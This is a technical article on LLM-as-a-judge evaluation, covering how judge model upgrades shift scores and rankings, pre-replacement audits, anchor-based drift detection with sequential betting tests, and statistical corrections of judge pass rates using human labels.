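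The formula recovers the weighted sum from the old score and then applies the new scale. If the weights do not all change by the same factor, some exchange between criteria will leave the old judge's score unchanged but change the new judge's. In the example, a proposal that gains a point of soundness and loses a point of novelty gets the same score from the old judge but a higher one from the new judge. If both judges score one proposal slightly above another, exchanging enough of its soundness for novelty, point for point, will reverse the new judge's ranking but not the old judge's. If the proposals are varied enough, some pairs will differ in this way, and the two judges will rank them in opposite orders.

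Real judges may not compute anything like a weighted sum. Researchers also can't observe z or w directly, so they can use an experiment to identify the kind of change but not which criterion gained weight.

### Three replacements on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested this with 348 machine learning proposals based on conference submissions from 2022 to 2026, for which they had human reviewers' soundness scores and lists of defects. They used 48 as anchors, including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones, and most of the rest as a wider pool. The judges were open models with fixed weights, so no provider could change them during the study. The researchers preregistered the main analyses before seeing the results.

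| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift on anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Average shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

The first three rows, which are in standard deviations of the scores, contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Gemma's shift is uncertain because its 95% interval on the pool runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter, and its shift on anchors was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

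The two Qwen versions differed mostly by a shift in scale. Running the same version twice already changed 24% to 29% of the top-30% selection, so most of the 37% change between versions was ordinary randomness. A straight-line conversion fitted on 40 to 80 pool proposals typically removed about 76% to 81% of the average gap between the versions' scores on other proposals. Fitting the conversion on 24 anchors instead made the gap slightly larger, so the examples used for recalibration need to resemble the outputs the judge will score.

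The new version of Gemma ranked the proposals in a different order from the old one. It was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals but 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Stretching the scale could also produce this pattern, but the best straight-line conversion between the two versions' scores reduced the spread of the gaps on individual proposals by less than 8%, and those gaps were fairly stable when the researchers ran both judges again.

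The new order was probably an improvement, because Gemma 4's scores correlated at 0.59 with the human soundness scores, while the other five judges reached 0.29 to 0.35. An evaluator would have good reason to adopt the new judge, but would have to rescore the old proposals before comparing them with new ones.

The new version of Mistral distinguished less between proposals in its scores than the old one did, with 93% of its pool scores on a single value. Its explanations were still specific to each proposal. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, which the old version had not done. The new version could apparently assess the proposals but failed to turn its assessments into useful scores.

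The 59% figure for Mistral needs some caution, partly because 38% of the old version's own selection changed between two runs. Also, if 93% of 300 proposals have the same score, at most 21 can rank above the rest, so a tie-breaking rule fills at least 69 of the 90 places in the top 30%. A later analysis of 220 proposals by Zhang and Yang found a change of about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma. The concentration of scores on one value is much clearer evidence of the failure.

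The failure also depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the new Mistral version's anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still below the old version's 0.94. On 48 pieces of code, half of them with a planted bug, the new version was much more lenient than the old one but separated good code from bad almost as well. A version that fails on one task may work on another, so an evaluator needs to check it on each.

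### Whether the two versions just know different things

Two versions might apply the same standard but have different information. The newer Qwen could identify 29% of the proposals by title, compared with 12% for the older one, so it may have had more information about some of the research. If that explained the gap, giving both versions the same facts should close it.

Zhang and Yang had another model extract neutral facts from each proposal, such as its method and the datasets it would use. Both versions then scored the proposal with these facts attached. As a placebo, the versions also scored it with general facts about the field, for example that reinforcement learning trains agents to make sequences of decisions. The table shows the size of the gap between versions, in standard deviations, on 80 proposals for Qwen and 48 for Gemma.

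| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring instructions only | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| With facts about the proposal | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| With placebo facts | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The real facts closed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations on average, and the data rule out an effect of 0.143 or more. The placebo facts closed it by more than the real ones did, although the difference could be due to chance. So the small effect of the real facts seems to come from adding a block of text to the prompt, not from what the text contains.

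Other information might still close the gap. The neutral facts matched only about 5% of the defects that human reviewers identified. The researchers also gave both versions a short list of defects, which matched 29% of those the reviewers found, but the results were inconclusive. A repetition with Mistral found no effect but was too small to rule out a fairly large one. The researchers did not test evidence written by experts.

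Guo also examined whether the new version notices different things in a paper. For 79 papers, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from the critiques by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, then had each version score both critiques without seeing the paper. Averaged over the two scorers, the share of papers accepted was 35 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5's critiques than with Opus 4.6's. The drop was the same when GPT-6.1 Sol scored the critiques.

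Harsher wording explains only part of this. Rewriting the critiques in neutral language, while keeping every technical point, still left a drop of 24 points. The rewritten critiques by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses listed for 30 of the papers and found that the text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. Much of the added strictness therefore seems to come from longer lists of mostly real problems. A reviewer who counts every minor weakness can still be too strict, because those problems may not justify rejecting a paper.

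Opus 5.5 also turned critiques into scores differently from Opus 4.6. When both versions saw only the same critique, Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 14 percentage points higher. When they could also see the paper, its rate was 14 points lower.

Telling both versions what standard to apply didn't remove the difference. When Guo told them that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

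Zhang and Yang found similar changes in the judges' explanations. For proposals whose score moved by at least one point, they had another model compare the two versions' explanations. The explanations had the same substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. No person checked these comparisons. If they are right, the new versions often assess the criteria themselves differently, so even the z in the model changes. A conversion from old scores to new ones is then even less likely to work.

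### Testing a new version before using it

Zhang and Yang propose a one-time audit of about 200 judge calls, which is enough for each version to score 48 anchors twice. The anchors have to come from the judge's actual task and include both sound and flawed outputs. The evaluator then asks three questions in order:

1. Has the new judge lost its resolution? If more than half of its scores fall on one value, or the gap between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30 standard deviations, don't use it.
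2. Has the order changed? If the two versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's rankings agree between repeated runs, rescore the outputs or keep the old judge.
3. Has only the scale shifted? If the versions disagree on more than 10% of pass or fail decisions, recalibrate on the anchors.

The order matters because a new judge that gives almost everything the same score may also have a different average from the old one. Someone who looked at the average first might try to recalibrate a judge whose scores contain almost no information.

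The second question is too strict. Zhang and Yang report repeated runs for four pairs of versions, and in all four, the versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself. Evaluators would then have to rescore every time, including for Qwen, where Zhang and Yang treat recalibration as the main remedy. Evaluators could instead ask how much the ranking changes beyond normal variation, and whether that change would affect their decisions.

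The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing most of their data but then tested them on two new pairs. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors. It still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, but the versions disagreed on 12.5% of the pass or fail decisions, so the audit recommended recalibration. On 220 pool proposals, the shift was larger (0.73 standard deviations) and the versions disagreed on 33% of decisions. Recalibration on the anchors reduced that to 19% but could not change which proposals ranked in the top 30%, because it left them in the same order.

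In the other pair, DeepSeek's pro model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its flash model. The audit again recommended recalibration, but the researchers did not test whether it helped.

The anchors understated the shift for GPT and overstated it for Gemma, so a small audit is better at identifying the type of change than its size. About 24 anchors were enough for judges that worked properly. Evaluators have to choose them deliberately, because 62% of random sets of eight did not include both a sound and a flawed proposal. They also need to check for repeated scores, because when the researchers resampled the anchors, the gap between sound and flawed ones revealed Mistral's failure only about half the time.

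Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that five changes of model version shifted the average score on 977 Brazilian student essays by between 19 and 133 points out of 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen scores drop sharply even if its students wrote as well as before. Recalibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline almost entirely.

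Individual scores improved much less. Across the judges, the typical error (the root mean squared difference from the human score) fell from 191 to 160 points. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before recalibration. Afterward it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, which is still too many errors for a decision about a student. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so some of these errors may be in the human scores.

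Twenty essays scored by both versions were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays. An evaluator has to collect the old version's scores while that version is still available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, before it had scored any of the English essays.

### Keeping the old judge

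Evaluators can avoid forced upgrades by using an open model and storing a copy. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for flattery in conversations, does this with GLM-5.3-Flash as its judge. It also includes 1,000 conversations with its judges' labels, which others can use to adapt a different judge. A judge adapted this way may copy mistakes in those labels, so evaluators still need to compare its labels with human ones.

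*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, instead lets its panel of judges change but gives each panel a version number. Old scores remain on the leaderboard under the panel that produced them, and readers can compare scores only within a version. This prevents false comparisons, but a model tested two years ago may have no score comparable with a new model's.

Even a judge that never changes can become outdated as the systems it evaluates improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judges given extra training on examples of good judging. They divided models that answer questions into an older, weaker group, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and a newer, stronger group, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B. The older models answered 17% to 26% of difficult mathematics problems correctly, and the newer ones 42% to 50%.

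Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model, so the judge couldn't succeed by recognizing a better model's style. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy on new questions after training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a judge to favor explanations that reach the right verdict over ones that reach the wrong one.

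| Judge | Trained on answers by | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Older models | 39.4% | 33.9% |
| | Newer models | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| | Older, then newer | 40.1% | 37.2% |
| Ministral 8B | Older models | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| | Newer models | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| | Older, then newer | 55.3% | 54.8% |
| Mistral 24B | Older models | 68.6% | 65.4% |
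| | Newer models | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| | Older, then newer | 66.8% | 66.1% |

Judges trained on older models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on newer models' answers, across all three judges and three training methods. Outdated training may not be the main cause, because the same three models were also 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on the newer answers without any of this training. This suggests that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot.

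The effect of retraining is better evidence that judges become outdated. On the newer answers, judges trained from scratch on newer models' answers beat those trained on older models' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the gains ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Retraining did little harm to the judges' ability to assess older answers. On the mathematics problems, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. A retrained judge can therefore usually replace the old one in comparisons that include older systems, but evaluators should still check whether its verdicts have shifted.

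Training the old judge further on newer answers raised its accuracy on those answers less than retraining from scratch did. The gains were 3.3 points for Llama, 0 for Ministral and 0.7 for Mistral, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 from retraining. Retraining therefore kept an advantage of about 4 points for each judge, although Singh and colleagues conclude that the advantage largely disappears. The further training took about 1,000 steps and retraining took about 2,800, so training the old judge for longer might have narrowed the difference.

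In 17 of 18 comparisons on the mathematics problems, judges were also less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training than on questions that had. The answers they judged were new in both cases. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for Mistral 24B. A team that tests a judge on its training questions will therefore overestimate the judge's accuracy on new ones.

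## How to tell a changed judge from a changed system

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses AI judges to look for faults in its products' replies. In one day, the share of replies that passed its factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11%. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) explains that the pass rate fell because a vendor had upgraded the judge model, not because the replies had become less accurate. The team had to spend time confirming this.

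A falling score can mean that the system under test got worse or that the judge became stricter, and the score alone doesn't show which. A company that guesses wrong may undo a good update or leave a real fault in place. A drop of 86 points in a day is large enough to make people suspect the judge, but a drop of three points over a month could easily have either cause.

The quickest check is to have the current judge rescore outputs from before the drop. The outputs are the same, so a consistent change in their scores must come from the judge. Evaluators can do this once before a planned replacement. But providers can update a model without notice, and adding rules to the prompt can make a judge more lenient, as Liao and colleagues found. To catch such changes, evaluators have to keep rescoring the same outputs while the product runs.

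### Mixing anchors into the stream

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a way to do this:

1. A cheap judge scores every new output, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a random sample of them (30% in the main tests). A statistical test combines the two sets of scores and raises a system alarm if quality on any criterion has dropped too far in any topic.
2. At regular intervals, the strong judge also scores an output chosen at random from an anchor set, which people labeled before monitoring began.
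3. A second test compares the judge's scores on the anchors with the human labels. It raises a judge alarm if the gap between them has changed since the start by more than chance would explain.
4. A rule turns the two alarms into a verdict of no change, a changed system or a changed judge.

| What happened | Scores on new outputs | Scores on anchors |
|---|---|---|
| The system got worse | Fall | Stay the same |
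| The judge became stricter | Fall | Fall |
| Both | Fall | Fall |

A change in the system can't affect the anchors, so only a change in the judge can move their scores. However, the last two rows look the same, because once the judge has changed, its scores can't show whether the system has also become worse.

### Evidence as a bet

For each anchor, the method takes the judge's score y and the human label h, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and rescales the gap between them so that it also lies between 0 and 1:

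g = (y − h + 1) / 2

The average of g for the original judge, over the whole anchor set, is the baseline q. The test then works like a gambler who starts with a fortune of 1 and repeatedly bets that the judge has become more lenient:

new fortune = old fortune × (1 + λ(g − q))

Here λ is the size of the bet. A second gambler bets that the judge has become stricter, using q − g in place of g − q. Each criterion has its own pair of gamblers, and the judge alarm goes off when any gambler's fortune reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of criteria and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

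Suppose a judge becomes 0.06 more lenient. Rescaling halves every difference, so g rises by 0.03. With λ = 1, each anchor multiplies the first gambler's fortune by 1.03. With one criterion and a 5% error rate, the threshold is 2 / 0.05 = 40.

| Anchors scored | 1 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | 1.03 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 19.2 | 40.2 |

The alarm goes off after 125 anchors. If the judge scores one anchor for every ten new outputs, that takes 1,250 outputs.

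This calculation assumes that every anchor shows the average change. In practice, the gap between the judge and the human label varies across anchors. If g had a standard deviation of 0.1, the same bet would typically need about 150 anchors. A larger bet makes the fortune grow faster when the gaps move as expected, but loses more when they don't. Li therefore sets λ from the earlier anchors, dividing the average change by the average squared change, so that bets are large only when the change has been consistent so far. A cap on λ keeps the fortune from falling below zero.

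The same human labels appear in g and in q, so they cancel out of the average change. A judge alarm therefore means only that the judge has changed, not necessarily for the worse. If the old judge was too strict, a more lenient one may agree with people more. Evaluators still need the human labels to find out which version agrees with people more.

### Why the evidence can be checked at any time

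If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. If the chance were 1 in 20, the gambler could stop on reaching 40 and would leave with at least 40 / 20 = 2 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Because the limit applies to the whole game, people can check the fortune after each anchor without increasing the risk of a false alarm. The bets on leniency and strictness each have at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, or at most 5% together.

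An ordinary significance test lacks this protection. Each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and those chances add up. Li applied a z-test, a standard test for a change in an average, to the most recent anchor scores and repeated it after every new one. It raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another, while the betting method raised one on only 3% of the same streams. Each stream had 240 anchor scores, but successive z-tests shared most of their data, so the 75% rate matches that of only 27 independent tests (1 − 0.95^27).

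Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from the baseline until they reach a threshold. It kept false alarms to 8% and 3% after calibration on 60 unchanged streams. But it detected the subtler of two real judge changes in only 8% of streams in the first dataset and 40% in the second, compared with 97% and 83% for the betting method.

The betting method's guarantee depends on an accurate baseline. Li's simulations reused stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. Many real judges' scores vary from run to run, so a baseline from a single run would be slightly wrong. The bets would then be slightly unfair, and even an unchanged judge could eventually set off the alarm. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce this problem.

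### Waiting before blaming the system

A stricter judge lowers the scores of both new outputs and anchors, so the system alarm may go off first. The rule therefore adds a guard window, a number of further outputs during which a judge alarm can still overrule the system alarm. With a guard window of 300, if the system alarm goes off at output 700, the verdict is a changed system only if no judge alarm follows by output 1,000. If a judge alarm comes first or goes off within the window, the verdict is a changed judge.

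A longer window delays the verdict on a real system fault but doesn't make a false judge alarm more likely. A longer window helps most when the anchor test is slow. In one experiment, Li made the judge 0.25 stricter, used a window of only 50, and scored one of 50 anchors after every 20 new outputs. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 streams from one dataset and 58 of 60 from the other. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five outputs, these errors fell to 0 and 5 streams.

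Li increased the size of the anchor set and the rate of scoring together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The rate probably mattered more, because it determines how quickly evidence arrives. A larger set mainly helps the anchors represent the full range of the judge's work.

### Tests on two judge changes

Li used two public datasets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains assistants' replies, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts. In each simulated stream of 1,200 outputs, any change began after output 300. There were two real changes to the judge:

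- **A different model version.** Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its average scores were up to 0.07 higher, except on correctness in HelpSteer2, where they barely changed.
- **A stricter prompt.** The model stayed the same, but new instructions told it to keep the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR.

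The table shows the results with 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five outputs.

| | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Version change: detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Version change: median delay | 498 outputs | 555 outputs |
| Stricter prompt: blamed on the judge, window of 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt: blamed on the judge, window of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
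| Only the system got worse: blamed on the system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| No change: false judge alarms | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

(The paper's text gives 240 of 240 for the stricter prompt on TL;DR, but its results cover 120 streams.)

The method never attributed the version change to the system, partly because the system alarm responds only to falling scores and this change raised them. The stricter prompt is therefore the better test of whether the method can distinguish the two causes. The method did well on that test, but half of the 120 streams also contained a real fault in the system. The rule counts "changed judge" as the right verdict for these streams too, so a team that took the verdict to mean the product was fine would miss the fault.

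The results cover one version change and one prompt change per dataset, replayed in many random streams, rather than 60 different updates. Every change also came early. After months without a change, the average of past gaps would respond more slowly to a new change, and the bets might stay small for longer. Evaluators could restart the test regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

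At the prices Li used, having the strong judge score every output would cost $1.56 per 1,000 outputs. The main setup costs about 64% of that, or $1.00, and anchor scores account for 20 of the 64 percentage points. With a window of 300, the cost can rise to 73% of the full-scoring cost. Another setup costs only 21%, but it missed most of the faults in the system. These figures exclude the one-time cost of having people label the anchors.

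### What frozen anchors miss

Frozen labels become outdated when the human standard changes, as it did with the Model Spec revision. A judge that correctly follows the new rules may then set off the judge alarm. Li recommends relabeling the anchors periodically.

A change that affects only some outputs is also hard to detect, because the test averages over all the anchors. If the judge becomes 0.06 more lenient on code only, and a sixth of the anchors contain code, the average of g rises by 0.005 instead of 0.03. In the example above, the test would then need about 740 anchors to raise an alarm, instead of 125. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, as they partly did when the new version of Gemma became stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Evaluators can run separate tests for strong and weak anchors or for each topic, but each extra test raises the threshold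 and needs enough anchors of its own.

The anchors also can't show how the judge handles kinds of output they don't contain. Suppose a chatbot starts to answer with tables, and the judge has always scored tables too low. Scores on new outputs fall while scores on the anchors stay the same, which correctly indicates that the system changed, but the product may be no worse. Scores can also fall because users start asking harder questions. So when the results indicate a changed system, people need to look at some recent outputs before reversing an update.

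The anchors can also leak into training data. If the judge's developer trains a new version on the anchors and their labels, that version may match the labels even as its verdicts on other outputs change. The risk is greatest for public datasets such as the two Li used. Sending private anchors to a provider reveals only the outputs, as long as the prompt leaves out the labels. Evaluators can check for leakage by occasionally comparing how often the judge agrees with people on the anchors and on similar outputs it has never seen. A much higher rate on the anchors would suggest leakage.

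### When raters and judge adjust to each other

Fresh human labels can fill some of these gaps. Netflix uses AI to write short explanations of why a member might like a film or series, and an AI judge decides which of them to show. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese article on a Netflix blog post, people score about 300 outputs a week, and Netflix retunes the judge if its verdicts drift from theirs. Another model rewrites the judge's rubric where the judge made mistakes, and a person must approve each change before it takes effect. Netflix also checks whether the judge rejects explanations for the same reasons as the human raters.

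Weekly labels cover new kinds of output, but raters who read the judge's explanations, or work under a rubric that a model helped write, may gradually adopt the judge's standard. Tuning also moves the judge towards the raters. The two can agree more and more while both move away from what users want, and comparing them would show only improvement.

Old anchors can reveal that the raters and the judge have drifted together if the anchors were labeled before the two began influencing each other. The judge's scores will move away from those labels, alerting the team. But the team may then ask its current raters to check the anchors, find that the raters agree with the judge, and conclude that the old labels were out of date. To guard against this, the team can keep the original labels after a refresh and have people who have never seen the judge's verdicts relabel some anchors.

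Evidence from outside the labeling process also helps. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends validating judges against what happens when real users receive the product. If a judge prefers a new version, an experiment can test whether users are better off with it. But user behavior is an imperfect standard too, because people may return more often to a chatbot that flatters them.

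### Rare failures at MagicSchool

When failures are rare, a small change in the judge can look like a large change in the product. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies contain a serious fault, and the judge flags all of them along with 1% of the good replies. It flags about 110 replies, and only about 9% of those are faulty. If the judge becomes slightly stricter and flags 2% of the good replies, it flags about 210 in total. If the number of faulty replies doubles instead, the total rises only to about 120.

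MagicSchool had this problem. Its 21 deployed evaluators each look for one kind of failure, such as false facts, excessive praise or a poor response to a student in crisis. They don't block replies, but their flags tell analysts what to review. Rohlfs and colleagues had a second model re-examine 140,000 failures from six months of evaluations, and it didn't confirm 94% of them. The team then made three changes:

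1. Most evaluators now run the same judge several times, up to five, and flag a reply only if every run fails it. The runs stop at the first pass, so most replies still need only about one call.
2. Each evaluator uses the model that worked best for its task, chosen from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. Many rubrics now require a clear failure that affects the reply as a whole. Previously, three phrases of praise could be enough to fail a reply for flattery. The new rubric requires at least five and also requires that the praise clearly crowd out the educational content.

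The team tested the evaluators on replies to 2,482 synthetic requests designed to be difficult. Before the changes, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct. Afterward they raised 88, of which 43 (49%) were correct. The rubrics appear to have contributed most, although the team didn't test each change separately. In an early trial on three evaluators, going from one run to three reduced flags by about 40%.

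The improvement in the share of correct flags is large, but the increase from 24 to 43 correct flags is less certain. People checked all 88 of the later flags, while fixed rules dismissed some of the earlier ones, possibly including real failures. The team also chose the final settings using the same 2,482 cases, so the evaluators may do worse on new ones. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 were for malformed or cut-off replies. Only 13 of the other 58 flags (22%) were correct.

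Fewer flags could also mean more missed failures. To check for this, the team assembled 570 synthetic examples of severe failures, and the new evaluators caught all of them. But some evaluators had only 12 examples, and the set leaves out borderline cases, which are harder to catch when the verdict must be unanimous. If a judge fails a borderline reply 80% of the time, five independent runs will all fail it only 33% of the time (0.8^5). MagicSchool records split verdicts separately at a lower priority, which suits a review queue but would be risky for a system that has to block harmful replies immediately.

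The two test sets can also help detect a changed judge, because their replies stay the same. A sudden rise in flags on the 2,482 ordinary replies would mean the judge has become stricter, while missing any of the 570 severe failures would suggest it has become too lenient. Rescoring some of these replies after the vendor's upgrade could have quickly shown that the judge caused the drop from 97% to 11%.

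### Google's audit guidance

Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarizes a three-part method for auditing AI judges that Google published in October 2026. The first part is to score the same output several times. Large differences suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. Stable scores are less informative. *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 judges, found that a judge can give highly repeatable verdicts and still be strongly biased by the order of the answers.

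The second part is to compare the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure such as kappa. Correcting for chance matters most when failures are rare, as they are at MagicSchool. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* describes 30 labels from an expert as far better than 300 from people without expertise. That advice is reasonable for deciding whether a judge is right, but 30 labeled examples can cover only a few kinds of output, so they may miss a change that affects only one topic.

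The third part is to use several judges. Each can score a single criterion, as MagicSchool's evaluators do, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Google also recommends having at least two different models score the same outputs, and says that comparing their scores can reveal worsening evaluation quality without immediate human review. Because judges often share errors, *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to those whose outputs are highly correlated. The comparison can also fail if both models change at the same time. Growing disagreement between two judges is a useful warning, but it could mean that either judge has changed or that the product has started to produce something they score differently. Having both judges rescore the anchors can help tell these cases apart.

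## How a few human labels can correct many judge scores

Even a judge that never changes can be consistently wrong. If it passes 70% of a product's replies and people would pass only 60%, its score stays 10 points too high no matter how many replies it evaluates. A small random sample of human labels shows the size of this error, which the evaluator can then subtract from the judge's average. This corrects averages such as pass rates and win rates, but it doesn't show which individual verdicts were wrong.

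The agreement rate isn't enough to correct a judge's scores, because it doesn't show the direction of the errors. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 90% of replies. If all its errors are false passes, its pass rate is 10 points too high, and if they are all false fails, it is 10 points too low. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) points out that 90% agreement therefore guarantees the right order of two systems only if their true pass rates are more than 20 points apart.

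### Two ways to correct a pass rate

Suppose the judge passes 7,000 of 10,000 replies. People label another 200 replies, drawn at random from the same product, and the judge evaluates those too.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| People fail | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The first correction, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the judge's average error. The judge passed 70% of the labeled replies and people passed 60%, so the judge was 10 points too generous:

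corrected rate = judge's rate on all replies − (judge's rate on labeled replies − human rate on labeled replies)

= 0.70 − (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.60

The second correction uses two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, here 108 / 120 = 0.9. Specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails, here 48 / 80 = 0.6. If θ is the true pass rate, the judge's pass rate should be:

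judge's rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.60

Rogan and Gladen published this formula for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI judges. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad replies equally often. In this example, J is 0.5.

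Both methods return the human pass rate on the labeled sample, because the judge passed 70% of the labeled replies and 70% of the 10,000. The 10,000 verdicts change the estimate only if the judge's pass rate on them differs from its pass rate on the labeled replies. If the judge had passed 72% of the 10,000, the first method would have given 62% and the second 64%. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so any labeling mistakes would carry over into their estimates.

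### When old labels stop working

Labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to reuse the same 200 labels for later batches of replies. The table shows what happens if the evaluator keeps using the first batch's corrections after something has changed.

| | True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Subtracting the average error | Using the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 60% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
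| More replies are good | 80% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Specificity falls to 0.5 | 60% | 74% | 64% | 68% |

In the second row, the judge still passes 90% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, so it passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of all replies. This happens to be correct because the false passes and false fails cancel out. The first method still subtracts 10 points, so its estimate shows only half of the improvement. The second method remains correct. Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations where the labeled set and the new outputs had different true pass rates.

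In the third row, the judge passes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of replies, and both old corrections are wrong. The second is further off because it divides by J, which turns the 4-point rise in the judge's pass rate into an 8-point error when J is 0.5. If J were 0.2, the error would be 20 points.

The remedy for the third case depends on why specificity fell. If the provider updated the judge, the evaluator can run the new version on the 200 labeled replies without collecting new human labels. It would pass 148 of them, or 74%. The average error is then 14 points, and both corrections again give 60%. But if the judge is the same and the product's faults have become harder to spot, rescoring the old replies will still show a specificity of 0.6, so people have to label recent replies. The anchor tests from the previous section can help tell these situations apart.

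The first method needs new labels whenever the judge's average error may have changed, which includes any real change in the product's quality. Labels for the second method can still be used when the proportion of good replies changes, as long as the kinds of good and bad replies stay the same. A new version of the system under test makes that less certain, since Singh and colleagues found that judges were less accurate on stronger models' answers. Both methods need new labels when the human standard is revised.

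Renewing the labels on a schedule and after every known change to the product is safer than waiting for proof that the error rates have changed. If people label 200 new replies and about 80 are bad, a fall in specificity from 0.6 to 0.5 is only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting that fall would require nearly 400 bad replies in each sample.

Sometimes the labeled sample never matched actual use, for example because the raters differ from the users. Collecting more labels the same way would not fix this, because they would come from the same wrong mix of people or outputs. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes a correction that uses ratings from a model prompted to respond as particular kinds of human raters.

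### How much precision the judge adds

The 200 human labels already gave an estimate of 60% without the judge. The judge is useful only if it makes that estimate more precise. The usual measure is the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate typically lies from the truth because of random sampling. For human labels alone it is:

√(θ(1 − θ) / m) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

Here m is the number of labeled replies. The 95% interval runs about two standard errors each way, or from 53% to 67%.

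Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for the method that subtracts the average error. The standard error is its square root:

variance = p(1 − p) / n + [(1 − θ)(1 − specificity) + θ(1 − sensitivity) − (p − θ)²] / m

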